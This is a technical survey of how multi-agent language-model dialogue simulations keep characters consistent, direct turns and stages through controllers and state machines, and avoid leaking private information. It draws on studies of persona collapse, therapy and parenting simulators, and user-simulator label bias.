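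These gains call for some caution because the researchers tested the model with the same judge that had rewarded it. They report that people's ratings of 30 lines from the trained models supported the improvement, but the judge's preferences still affect what a model learns. One patient, Alex, has imposter syndrome and attributes his successes to luck. The judge failed his remark that he felt he was on borrowed time and that one wrong move would bring everything down, which describes imposter syndrome well. It passed the lines in which he said outright that he was faking it and had just been lucky. A model trained on such verdicts may learn to recite its character's description.

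GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the trained models are compatible with that worry. It gave the chat partner 96% for coherence and 92% for persona quality, but gave the patient 50% for coherence and 40% for adapting to the conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues did not report the same ratings for the untrained patient, so the training may not have caused its low scores.

### A thousand characters, a few personalities

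An agent can follow its description closely and still be a poor stand-in for a person, which becomes obvious when an author creates many agents. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and politics to hobbies. The agents answered a 44-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

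Each set of answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Coverage is the share of real people with at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close the real person's human neighbours are. Clustering is about 0.5 when points scatter at random and approaches 1 when they form clumps. Complexity estimates how many independent ways people differ from those most like them. The last column below is the gap, in standard deviations, between personas told to be high in a trait and those told to be low.

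| Who answered | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

Xiao and colleagues use the term "persona collapse" for cases where different descriptions produce similar people. Adding more personas barely helped. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, gave varied answers, but they fell almost entirely outside the human range and largely didn't reflect the traits it was given.

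The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them most. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 (where 1 is perfect) had a gap of more than 6. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between typical human groups, but the comparison is harsh because those groups were not chosen for having opposite traits. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people already differ by about four standard deviations. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is exaggerated even by that standard.

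Extra training for role-play made collapse worse. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on literary characters, chose the middle answer 83.7% of the time. Abdulhai and colleagues used different training and did not test whether their patients remained different from one another. Anyone who trains for consistency should also measure whether the characters remain different.

When the agents introduced themselves in their own words, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. The political views assigned to the agents explained at most 0.5% of the differences in their answers to moral questions. None of the eight models was a leading commercial model, so how much collapse occurs in those is still unknown.

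### The assistant inside the character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw characters turn back into the default assistant in models' behavior. Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these activations while models played many kinds of characters. The main direction along which the activations differed, which they call the Assistant Axis, ran from characters close to the helpful assistant to those far from it. A model's position on the axis shows how far it has moved from its default character, and pushing it away from the assistant end makes it more likely to identify as something else.

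Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis, as some prompts are designed to do. The model moved most when users showed emotional distress or asked it to reflect on its own nature, while practical work tended to keep it near the assistant. This is consistent with how quickly characters faded in the dialogues about recipes and travel, though nobody measured the axis in those.

Lu and colleagues also found that limiting how far the activations can move along the axis stabilises a model's behaviour. But they wanted to keep the model in its assistant persona, which simulation authors usually want it to avoid. The axis also measures only distance from the assistant, so a model could stay at the same point on it while its character changed from a retired teacher to a lawyer. In a therapy simulation, the method might be more useful for the therapist, because the client is in distress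 throughout.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence that it keeps a character |
|---|---|---|
| Description in every call | A few hundred tokens each time | Steady characters in *ANIMASK*; fading in tasks over many rounds |
| Reminders | A line in each prompt | Many failures remained despite them |
| Retrieving relevant facts | A search before each reply | Luz de Araujo and colleagues propose it but did not test it |
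| A larger model | More per reply | Better for biography, not for a depressed patient |
| Training | Hours to days on several processors | Large gains on the score used in training |
| Limiting activations | Little at run time, but needs access to the model's internals | Tested for the assistant, not for an assigned character |

Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their agents of the role at every step and regenerated replies when an agent forgot it, so the 0.619 for Llama-3.1-8B is a score with reminders. They did not run the same conversations without reminders, which might have scored lower, so the table may understate how much reminders help.

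Retrieval could help with long histories because it would shorten the text that competes with the description. But if the program searches everything the agent has said, it will also find its mention of the law firm, just as Isabella's memories brought back interests that other characters had given her. A safer design would search the original description and the partner's lines, and treat the agent's own claims as unconfirmed.

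Someone using a commercial model through its public interface usually cannot adjust its activations and may not be able to train it. A practical approach is to choose a capable model, include the full character description in every call, and have a judge compare each line with that description. The judge should also receive the conversation so far, which would have exposed Ethan's charity work.

An author sometimes wants a character to change during a conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise a character for changing its mind with good reason. A patient who never improves over 60 lines of good therapy is as unrealistic as one who recovers in two. A furious landlord in a rehearsal should perhaps soften after a real apology, but not after a polite greeting. The author can put that condition in the description, but the system still has to determine during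 the conversation whether it has been met.

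## Directing turns, stages and endings from outside the speakers

An author can write into the furious landlord's description that he softens only after a real apology. The landlord agent then has to judge the apology, and a model trained to be agreeable will probably accept a weak one. A controller separate from the speakers can make that judgment instead, and can also decide who speaks, what stage the conversation is in and when it ends. CAMEL's stopping rules and optional critic are simple controllers. Other controllers give the speakers much less freedom, and some limit them to a fixed list of actions.

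### Settings written into the prompt

The simplest way to direct a conversation is to set values in the prompt. Li and Gupta (2026), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Task-Specific Conversations?*, had several models each write both sides of conversations between an entrepreneur and an AI business adviser. The prompt set nine parameters, including the number of turns, the entrepreneur's formality, a focus level from 1 to 5, and a smoothness grade from A (logical transitions) to F (random jumps between topics).

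The parameters changed the conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 111 different business topics when given detailed backgrounds and parameters, but only 35 when given a brief background and no parameters.

The numbers did not give fine control, though. Conversations at focus levels 1 and 5 differed clearly, but levels 2, 3 and 4 scored about the same for coherence. Grade F conversations, which should have been chaotic, stayed nearly as close to the topic as those with no grade. Li and Gupta suspect that training on human ratings makes models less likely to write poor conversation, even on request. A hotel customer given "resistance 3" may therefore behave the same as one given 2 or 4. It is safer to use two or three levels and describe the behaviour expected at each.

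### Rebuilding the prompt every turn

A program can also write a new prompt for every message. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) simulates a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative discussing questions such as whether the public should have more freedom to roam. Three small open models played the parts for ten rounds.

Each prompt combined the agent's persona and task, the recent conversation, three passages from the agent's own documents, and an optional rule template. The light template told the agent to answer the question first and then cite one or two pieces of evidence. The structured template told it to list arguments for and against, unresolved conflicts and chances to cooperate, and then to answer in at most three sentences.

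| Template | Responds to the last speaker | Cites its documents | Avoids repeating itself | Matches its persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Light | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Structured | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The templates changed how the agents argued but hardly affected how closely their messages matched their personas. Bo and colleagues write that both templates increased rebuttals, but in their averages, rebuttals fell from 28% of messages without a template to 22% with the structured one.

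They also gave the persona, the conversation and the documents weights between 0 and 2. The program turns each weight into one of three instructions, and the model receives the instruction instead of the number. For example, a high persona weight becomes an instruction to state the role and position first. Without a template, raising the persona weight from 1.0 to 1.5 increased rebuttals from 28% to 45% of messages.

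An adaptive version added 0.1 to the conversation's weight each round and subtracted 0.1 from the documents' weight, with corrections for agents that ignored either one. The averages barely moved, perhaps because the instructions soon stop changing. The documents' weight drops into the lowest band in round 2 and the conversation's weight rises into the highest band in round 3, after which only a correction changes the instructions.

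### Choosing who speaks next

Two agents can alternate, but with three or more, something has to choose who speaks next. The simplest methods use a fixed order or a score. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial multiplayer game in which every player owns a character that also acts by itself, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. When several characters compete for one character's attention, the program picks the one with the highest relationship score and breaks ties at random. A player's instruction always takes priority over a reply to another character, and replies take priority over spontaneous actions.

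This choice needs no extra model call and keeps characters from scattering their attention, but it could make a group of friends ignore a newcomer indefinitely. Guo and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of choosing.

A model can make the choice instead, based on what the speakers have just said. The therapy simulator described below does this, and its rules show how easily such instructions can conflict.

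### A game master that rules on events

In an ordinary two-agent chat, nothing checks what a speaker claims to have done. If the hotel customer writes that it has just found a room across the street for $150, the clerk has to negotiate against an offer the customer made up.

Concordia, a Google DeepMind simulation library, adds a game master, named after the storyteller in tabletop role-playing games. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes how agents propose actions, and the game master decides the outcome of each one and states what happened. If the customer looks up rival prices, the game master supplies the result.

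The game master is usually a language model too, but ordinary code can keep track of important facts. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced Concordia, describes a component that tracks locations and can give each character its own location without revealing the others'. A similar component could count the hotel's free rooms so that the clerk cannot sell the same one twice.

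Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe a later version in which the simulation's author builds the game master from the same kinds of parts as the characters. The game master can follow a fixed speaking order or generate one as the scene develops. They warn that one configuration cannot serve every purpose equally well. A game master set up to produce a good story may bend cause and effect, for example by making a cheaper hotel turn up whenever the negotiation gets dull. That would ruin a study of how people behave.

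### Stages: a couple in therapy

Many conversations follow a recognisable course, and a state machine like those that controlled older game characters can keep a simulated conversation on that course. The program gives the agents new instructions at each stage, and the agents write the dialogue.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Couple Conflict*, built such a system for training couples therapists. It centres on the demand–withdraw pattern, in which one partner criticises and presses for change while the other goes quiet or defends, and each behaviour makes the other worse. Alex, who demands, and Jordan, who withdraws, both run on GPT-4o-mini. The trainee types to one or both of them, and they answer in text and a synthesised voice, with avatars that show an emotion for each stage.

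The researchers took the stages from interviews with two experienced therapists, then looked for them in transcripts of seven real sessions. Problem raising and wrap-up occurred in all seven, but de-escalation occurred in only four.

| Stage | Alex | Jordan | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Greets briefly | Greets guardedly | The partners start discussing problems |
| Problem raising | Lists what Jordan did wrong, in detail | Minimises or complains back | The discussion becomes an argument |
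| Escalation | Uses "you always" and "you never" | Turns sarcastic, silent or hostile | The therapist calms things, or a partner shares vulnerable feelings |
| De-escalation | Resists, then considers another view | Opens up cautiously | One partner shares vulnerable feelings with the other |
| Enactment | Speaks to Jordan directly, with less blame | Engages and shares feelings | The therapist begins to close |
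| Wrap-up | Shows some hope, worries about follow-through | Relaxes, is cautiously optimistic | The session ends |

After each message from the therapist, a model reads the recent conversation and the list of past stages and returns the name of the current one. The listed transitions only go forward, but a general guideline that ongoing anger means escalation lets the couple start fighting again. In a pilot study, five therapists found that escalation sometimes lasted so long that they never reached the later stages. Wang and colleagues then added rules in code that override the model:

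- The couple cannot escalate in the first five turns.
- If they have not escalated by turn 7 and are still raising problems, they must.
- After two consecutive turns of escalation, they must de-escalate.
- Once the wrap-up begins, the session cannot go back.

The third rule is a problem for training because it counts the therapist's turns regardless of their quality, so the couple calms down after two interventions even if both are clumsy. The landlord who softens at the first polite sentence has the same problem.

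Another model call chooses the next speaker based on the last five turns and the current stage. If the therapist addresses Alex by name, Alex answers. If the therapist addresses nobody in particular, both partners answer. If Alex talks about what "you" did, meaning Jordan, Jordan answers. If a partner doesn't address the other, the therapist speaks next. The partners can argue with each other for up to three turns while raising problems and up to five during escalation, unless the therapist interrupts. The published prompt contradicts itself, because one rule gives the therapist the next turn after the therapist's own message and a constraint at the end forbids this.

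### Why the fights were more convincing

Twenty-one licensed therapists spent 15 minutes with this system and 15 with a baseline whose prompts contained only a name, the scenario and a difficulty level. They used the two in random order and did not know how the systems differed. Both systems had the same voices, avatars and scenarios. On a five-point scale, the therapists rated the full system 4.16 for overall realism and 3.95 for usefulness to novice trainees, compared with 2.71 and 2.62 for the baseline.

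The ratings for each stage show where control made the most difference. These values follow from the coefficients of the study's regression:

| Stage | Baseline | Full system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 3.38 | 4.06 | 0.68 |
| Problem raising | 3.15 | 4.38 | 1.23 |
| Escalation | 2.64 | 4.34 | 1.70 |
| De-escalation | 2.88 | 4.28 | 1.40 |
| Enactment | 3.32 | 4.00 | 0.68 |
| Wrap-up | 3.19 | 3.87 | 0.68 |

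(The three differences of 0.68 are identical because the regression had no separate terms for those stages.)

The most likely explanation is that chat models are already good at greeting people, sharing feelings and ending on a hopeful note, but bad at arguing. The baseline couple was least realistic in escalation, where politeness is out of place, and de-escalation also suffers if there was no real fight to calm. A judge model classified only 4.9% of the baseline agents' turns as fitting the demander or withdrawer role, compared with 70.7% in the full system. One therapist wrote of the full system, "They came in and started fighting, just as they do at home." The baseline agents had no instructions to play those roles, so the 4.9% reflects how a model plays a spouse without guidance.

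We can't tell from the study how much of this gain came from the stages, because the full system also had contrasting personalities and direct arguments between partners. A good pair of character descriptions might have produced much of the gain alone. The experiment measured experienced therapists' opinions of the simulator, not whether trainees learned from it.

The stage model was fairly reliable, matching human labels in 83% of cases. Most of the trouble was in problem raising, where human coders agreed with only about half of the model's labels.

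### A parent, a child and a moderator

*SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates parents talking to teenagers about sexual health, and controls the conversation mostly through the child agent's engagement score. The score runs from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 mean disengaged. The child agent also has an age, a gender and an attitude. A parent agent plans the conversation in advance and follows published advice for parents. A moderator agent only decides when to end the conversation.

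On each turn, the child agent rates what the parent has just said. Open questions, caring and empathy count in the parent's favour, while hostility, embarrassment and poor communication count against. The program converts the ratings into a target êₜ and moves the child's average engagement part of the way towards it:

μₜ = 0.7 μₜ₋₁ + 0.3 êₜ

It then draws the actual score at random from around μₜ. A resistant child starts at 0. If the parent's next two lines both earn a target of 2, the average rises to 0.6 and then to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.02. A ceiling, drawn at random between 1.0 and 1.8 for resistant children, keeps even an excellent parent from winning them over completely. This suits the landlord better than a count of turns, because the apology has to be good and one good sentence is not enough.

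The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and had GPT-5 mini judge which set of dialogues was more varied. It preferred the full system in 75% of comparisons with a version without the engagement score, and in 83% of comparisons with one without specific scenarios. When the parent's plan was removed, it preferred the full system in 50% of comparisons and the reduced version in 17%. Removing the ceiling made little difference. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so each probably comes from about twelve comparisons.

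Without the moderator, conversations ran for a fixed number of turns. Their naturalness rating fell from 2.97 to 2.82 out of 3, but their ratings for warmth, information and encouragement rose slightly, perhaps because the parent had more time to be warm and informative. The researchers also read 20 dialogues from the full system and found a child's question left unanswered in four, although the moderator was instructed to stop when the child had no more questions. They found no unanswered questions in the 20 dialogues they read from each of the five comparison systems.

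### The hotel as a state machine

The specification for the invented hotel conversation was a greeting, a price objection, a counter-offer, and then a booking or a walk-away. To turn it into a state machine, the author has each agent return a small form with its message, listing a move such as "object" or "accept" and any price. A program can then apply most of the rules without calling a model. The hotel's list price is $240 and the customer's private limit is still $200.

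| Stage | Rule | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | The clerk has quoted $240 | Price objection |
| Price objection | The customer has objected to the price | Counter-offer |
| Counter-offer | The clerk has named a lower price than before | Decision |
| Decision | The customer accepts at $200 or less | Booked |
| Decision | The customer objects, and the clerk has made one counter-offer | Counter-offer |
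| Decision | The customer leaves, or objects to a second counter-offer | Walked away |
| Booked or walked away | Each agent has sent one closing line | End |
| Any stage before booking | An agent asks or answers something else | No change, for at most four messages |

Without the last rule, the program would have no way to handle a question about parking.

Suppose the clerk has come down to $220 with breakfast. The customer agent drafts "That's much more reasonable, I'll take it," with the move "accept" and the price 220. The program compares 220 with the customer's limit of 200, finds no permitted transition, and discards the draft before it reaches the clerk. It then sends the customer agent a short instruction to object or leave. The new draft thanks the clerk for the breakfast and says that the room still costs too much. The program approves this draft and returns to the counter-offer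 stage. If the second draft had also accepted the offer, the program could have sent a stock refusal instead.

This guarantees that the customer never books above the limit, as long as the form matches the message. A customer who writes "Great, see you Thursday" and marks it "object" would get through, so the author needs to check the wording too. The transcript is good data for training a model to play a thrifty customer, but it isn't evidence that the original model can bargain, since that model tried to overspend.

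### Limiting what an agent can do

The same rule can be part of the customer's environment. The customer agent could have a booking tool attached to a payment card with a $200 limit. The card would decline charges above that, giving the customer a reason to object without outside instruction.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test customer-service agents for a phone company. The simulated user has a simulated phone, with 30 tools for checking and changing its state. When the service agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated user checks the phone and reports what it finds. It doesn't need a long prompt about which symptoms to describe, and it can't solve the problem just by saying that the phone works now.

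The researchers read conversations from this setting and from two older ones, retail and airline, where instructions alone control the user.

| Setting | Conversations | Any user error | Error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The drop in all errors is large, but the drop in serious ones is less certain, since 6% is three conversations and retail's 12% is six. Fixing a phone also differs from returning shoes, and Barres and colleagues have not yet tested whether giving the retail and airline users tools produces the same gain.

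A list of permitted actions can cause errors when a program has to match the model's intention to one of them. Some Concordia simulations, such as the one in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), avoid this by having agents choose from multiple-choice options. Guo and colleagues' game has 378 possible behaviours and matches the model's choice to the one with the closest name. In tests, it found a reasonable match for 87% of conversational actions but only 63% of physical gestures. It turned an intention to comfort a sad friend into an expression of sadness, and a warm smile into an intimate gesture.

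### When to stop, and who decides

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations in which researchers gave two copies of a model minimal, open-ended prompts, with no task and no set ending. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness and the models' own existence, then to effusive gratitude. By thirty turns, most had reached spiritual themes such as cosmic unity, and some had dwindled to emoji or almost empty messages.

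CAMEL's endless goodbyes look like a milder version of this. A plausible cause is that each agreeable speaker matches the other's last message and goes a little further, so neither changes the subject or leaves. Other models may well settle into a different pattern. An author can let two copies of the chosen model talk for fifty messages without directions to see where a simulation will drift when its instructions weaken.

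One remedy is to let a speaker end the conversation. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, the simulated user sends a message containing only a fixed signal when its task is fully satisfied. The user's prompt has no signal for giving up, although some of the tasks are impossible. A simulated hotel customer needs both signals, because otherwise it can end the conversation only when it is satisfied.

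An outside rule can end the conversation without any judgment about its content. Guo and colleagues make each reply in a chain less likely than the one before:

P(s) = max(0, 1 − 0.2 (s − 1))

The chance of another reply falls with the depth of the chain, s, from 100% to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and then to zero. In a test with five characters, 20 chains ran with this rule and 20 without it. All 20 chains without the rule continued until they reached the safety limit of ten replies, while all 20 with it ended by themselves after 4.4 steps on average. The result held for other pairs of characters and for a friendly opening instead of an argumentative one.

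Stopping at random works for background chatter in a game, where an unfinished exchange matters little. It would work badly for a negotiation or a talk with a worried child. Those conversations should end after a specific event, such as a booking or an answered question, or at a message limit if that event never happens.

### What direction costs

| Step | What the author has to write | Extra work before a reply |
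|---|---|---|
| Settings in the prompt | A definition of each level | None |
| Prompt rebuilt each turn | Templates, weights and documents | A search of the documents |
| Next-speaker rule | An order of priority | None with a score, one model call otherwise |
| Game master | Components for the facts that matter | Usually at least one model call for each action |
| State machine | Stages, instructions for each and every transition | One model call, or none if code can check the rule |
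| Limits on actions | Tools, a database and tests | A tool call or a match against a list |

The amount of writing grows quickly. The therapy simulator needed interviews, coded transcripts and a pilot before its rules worked. For the phone company, Barres and colleagues had models draft the databases, tools and tests, then corrected them by hand and refined everything at the end. This work yielded many tasks, because 15 groups of small faults combine into 2,285 tasks that a program can check. Vezhnevets and colleagues propose dividing the work, so that an engineer writes reusable parts and a designer assembles them into scenarios without programming.

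Delay matters most when a person is waiting. A trainee in the therapy simulator waits while the system chooses a stage and a speaker and then generates the reply. In the multiplayer game, characters act on their own only every 40 seconds to keep costs down, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them slow to react to fast-moving events.

The effect of outside control on variety depends on what the author varies. Li and Gupta, and Tabarsi and colleagues, got more varied conversations from different scenarios and settings than from bare prompts. But a loosely controlled simulation of family conversations scored higher than *SafeTalkCoach* for overall variety, 4.13 against 3.67 out of 5. Part of that variety came from parents who spoke 140 words at a time, compared with 47 in *SafeTalkCoach*, and who gave too much information in all 20 dialogues that people checked. Tabarsi and colleagues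 accept the lower variety in exchange for realistic children and parents who follow the advice.

Strict stages can also make the speakers contradict themselves. In the therapy simulator, 87.9% of the agents' turns were consistent with what they had said before, compared with 93.7% in the baseline. Most of the difference came from Jordan, who has to switch from sarcasm to openness whenever the stage changes. A trainee who uses the simulator several times may notice that the fight always starts by the seventh turn and cools after two more.

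## Steering a conversation without giving speakers knowledge they would not have

The state machine can stop the hotel customer from booking above $200 without telling it anything about the clerk. Other ways of steering add information to a speaker's prompt that the simulated person sometimes could not have. For example, a hotel guest doesn't know the clerk's lowest price, and doesn't know at the first greeting that the conversation will end in a walk-out. An agent given either fact may follow the specification perfectly, but its behaviour is then poor evidence of how a guest and a clerk would deal with each other.

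### One writer with both secrets

The most direct leak comes from having one model write every line. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured its effect with 90 scenarios from SOTOPIA, a collection of role-play situations for testing social skills. Each character has a private goal. For example, someone is selling an antique chair for $100, and the other character's goal is to buy it for $80. The researchers compared three arrangements:

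- **Script:** one model reads both characters' profiles, secrets and goals, and writes the whole conversation at once.
- **Agents:** two models take turns, and each reads only its own character's information.
- **Mind readers:** two models take turns, but each also reads the other character's goal and secrets.

They ran 450 conversations per arrangement with each of GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters met their goals. Scripts and mind readers scored significantly higher than agents. In the bargaining scenarios, 94% of scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of the conversations between agents, who tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

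In another task, two strangers at a party tried to work out which friend they had in common. On average, the right name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between agents. In one script, a guest says that he came to meet new people, then asks about the mutual friend by name: "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?"

The mind readers help explain these results. At the party, they did about as well as the scripts, so knowing the other's list was enough. In bargaining, they did significantly worse, even though they knew the other side's goal. A mind reader still pursues its own goal, whereas a single writer decides for both sides and can have them agree.

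The study compared the arrangements only with each other, so 30% may not be a realistic sales rate. Two people whose price limits don't overlap should fail to agree, but separate agents may also miss deals that people would find.

Human judges found the scripts much more natural than the agents' conversations. The agents were long-winded, and telling them to be brief didn't easily fix this. Someone choosing by fluency would therefore pick the scripts, even though they give speakers knowledge they would not have.

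Zhou and colleagues then tested whether agents could learn from scripts. They had GPT-3.5 write both sides of 1,252 conversations, split these into examples that included only the current speaker's goal, and trained GPT-3.5 on them. The trained agents sounded as natural as the scripts and closed 93% of sales, up from 30%, probably because they had learned to agree rather than to bargain. They barely improved at the party task. One trained agent opened by asking about Chris, who liked mountain biking, and then about Demetrius. It had learned from the scripts to name a friend immediately, but it lacked the script writer's knowledge of both speakers.

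Published descriptions do not always make clear which arrangement a simulation uses. The Smallville paper describes characters who reply in turn from their own memories, but Zhou and colleagues found that the initial code had a single model write the social interactions. In that version, private information was less secure than the separate memory streams suggest. Zhou and colleagues propose that every simulation come with a "simulation card" that states, among other things, what each agent can see.

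### Do better models close the gap?

In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and added a third system. Before each reply, its agents write down what the partner seems to believe, want, intend and feel. They then draft several replies, and three judge prompts score the drafts for empathy, strategy and consistency with the character.

| Measure | One writer | Separate agents | Agents that infer the partner's state |
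|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met (0 to 10) | 8.87 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| Secrets kept (−10 to 0) | −2.33 | −1.77 | −1.01 |
| Believability (0 to 10) | 8.95 | 8.17 | 9.19 |
| Human raters' overall preference | 40.5% | 23.5% | 36.0% |

The single writer still met the most goals but was the worst at keeping secrets. In one conversation, a character named Kai mentions only "a personal situation", but Chen replies "Family comes first".

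The inferring agents recovered more than half of the gap in goals without reading the other side's secrets. That may be partly because they could choose among several drafts. Shangguan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time but measured the effects mainly on speech and video, so we can't tell which part improved the dialogue.

The gap was also much smaller in the 22 human raters' scores than in the automatic judge's. On a five-point scale, the raters gave the single writer 3.82 for achieving goals and the ordinary agents 3.76.

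A single writer also needs less computation. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a system that generates spoken dialogues for training speech models, writes each conversation in one pass and reports using much less computation with no loss of quality. This is sensible for a chat about weekend plans, where neither speaker has anything to hide, but in customer support the assistant has to find out what is wrong. The instructions in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) include "Do not script the full dialogue in one pass", and the simulated customer reveals hidden details over several turns.

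### What the containment result proves

Luo and Laban prove that separate agents can reproduce anything a single writer produces under matched settings. They define a configuration λ = (θ, ω, c), where θ is the model, ω its sampling settings (such as how much randomness it uses) and c the prompt. A single writer generates every turn xₜ with one configuration:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; λ*)

Separate agents use λ_A when A speaks and λ_B when B speaks. If the author sets λ_A = λ_B = λ*, each turn, and therefore the whole conversation, has the same probabilities as before. So F_one ⊆ F_multi, where each F is the set of probability distributions over conversations that the corresponding approach can produce.

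But λ* includes the single writer's prompt, which contains both characters' secrets, so the separate agents match the writer only if each knows the other's secret. Zhou and colleagues' mind readers had both secrets and still bargained differently from the scripts. This doesn't contradict the proof, which requires identical prompts, because each mind reader was prompted to play one character.

Luo and Laban add that the reverse does not hold, since only separate agents can have different prompts and sampling settings. This is plausible, but they prove only the first direction. To prove that the reverse fails, they would need an example of two agents whose conversations no single prompt could reproduce.

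The result shows that an author who uses separate agents can still produce any kind of conversation that a single writer could. It does not show that the conversations will be better, and Luo and Laban say that showing that would take an experiment. In the experiments above, separate agents with private prompts met fewer goals and sounded less natural.

### Shoppers who already know the answer

Separating the agents does not help if one agent's prompt contains the answer. This happens in tests of conversational recommenders, which suggest products or films in a chat. The tester gives the simulated user a target item, and the recommender succeeds if it names that item. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) argues that such tests become guessing games because they assume that users arrive with their preferences already fixed.

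Real shoppers rarely want one particular item, according to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025). Yet more than 80% of cases in ReDial, a dataset often used to test these systems, have a single right answer. The study gives its simulated users an overall goal instead of a target item. *Interplay* (2026) trains one model as the user and another as the recommender, and gives them a summary of preferences and the target item's attributes without naming the item. This tells the models less about the target than naming it would, but a long enough list of attributes could still identify it.

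*Re2A* (2026) still uses a target item. It gives its simulated user a hidden target and an instruction to keep it private, and the user accepts only that item. The instruction may stop the user from naming the item, but the model still has access to the target when it writes each reply. A real shopper might also have been happy with a different item.

### Labels that carry the old assistant's mistakes

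An outcome can also leak through a label that looks like a description of the user. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, start by defining what a controlled simulator should do. Let hₜ₋₁ be the conversation so far, uₜ the user's next message and z a control variable, meaning a value that steers the simulator, such as a trait, a goal or an outcome. The simulator should draw its message from

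P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z)

which is the distribution of what real users with the value z would say at that point. It should keep doing so when it meets an assistant that wasn't in its training data, since testing new assistants is usually the purpose.

Developers commonly build such simulators from conversations between real users and an existing assistant. A model reads each finished conversation and labels it, for example "booked a flight but forgot the passport number", and the developers train a simulator to write the user's lines given the label. The problem is that the label describes events that the old assistant helped cause.

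Suppose a hotel chain has logs of 100 customers. Its old booking assistant quoted a wrong date or price to 30 of them, who then gave up, and the other 70 booked. The chain trains a simulator on these logs and tests other assistants with 30 simulated customers labelled "gives up" and 70 labelled "books". Assume that the simulated customers behave as labelled, and that real customers give up if and only if the assistant makes an error.

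| Assistant | Real customers who would give up | Simulated customers with outcome labels | Simulated customers told to leave after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, errs with 30 of 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| New, never errs | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Worse, errs with 60 of 100 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

When labels fix each customer's outcome, every assistant gets the same score. That score is correct for the old assistant, so a check against the logs would pass, but even with that assistant the wrong customers leave. The assistant doesn't know the labels, so on average it makes errors with 9 of the 30 customers who must give up and 21 of the 70 who must book. The other 21 customers who must give up do so after a correct answer.

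### The theorem and its conditions

The first theorem of Tennenholtz and colleagues gives the size of this error. Let τ be a whole conversation, aₜ the assistant's reply at turn t, ẑ the label and P_old a probability in the logs of the old assistant. Then

P_sim(τ) / P(τ) = E[ ∏ₜ P_old(ẑ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / P_old(ẑ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ) ]

where E averages over the labels that the conversation could receive. Each fraction compares how likely the label was just before the assistant's reply with how likely it was just after. If the reply made no difference, the fraction is 1.

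In the hotel example, suppose the assistant answers correctly and the customer books. In the logs, the probability of booking was 0.7 before the reply and 1 after a correct reply. The fraction is 0.7/1 = 0.7, so the simulator produces this conversation 0.7 times as often as it should. If the assistant is always correct, 100 simulated conversations contain about 70 bookings instead of 100.

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a less extreme example. Users buy one item 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it and another item 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended the two equally often, so its sales rate was 50%. A new assistant that always recommends the first item would sell 80% of the time, but the simulator still estimates 50%, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of the true rate.

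The theorem applies when the assistant's replies affect the probability of the label. It also assumes that the simulator has learned the logged behaviour perfectly, so using a better language model as the simulator would not remove the bias. Improving the new assistant would not remove it either, because that assistant's probabilities don't appear on the right-hand side.

A second theorem shows how the problem can grow with the length of the conversation. Suppose half of all users open with request A and half with request B. The old assistant succeeded with every A and half of the Bs, so two thirds of its successful users had opened with A. A stricter new assistant succeeds with half of the As and a tenth of the Bs, so five sixths of its successful users would open with A. A simulator that learned from the old assistant's conversations and is told that the user will succeed therefore opens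 with A too rarely, and this error occurs before the new assistant has replied.

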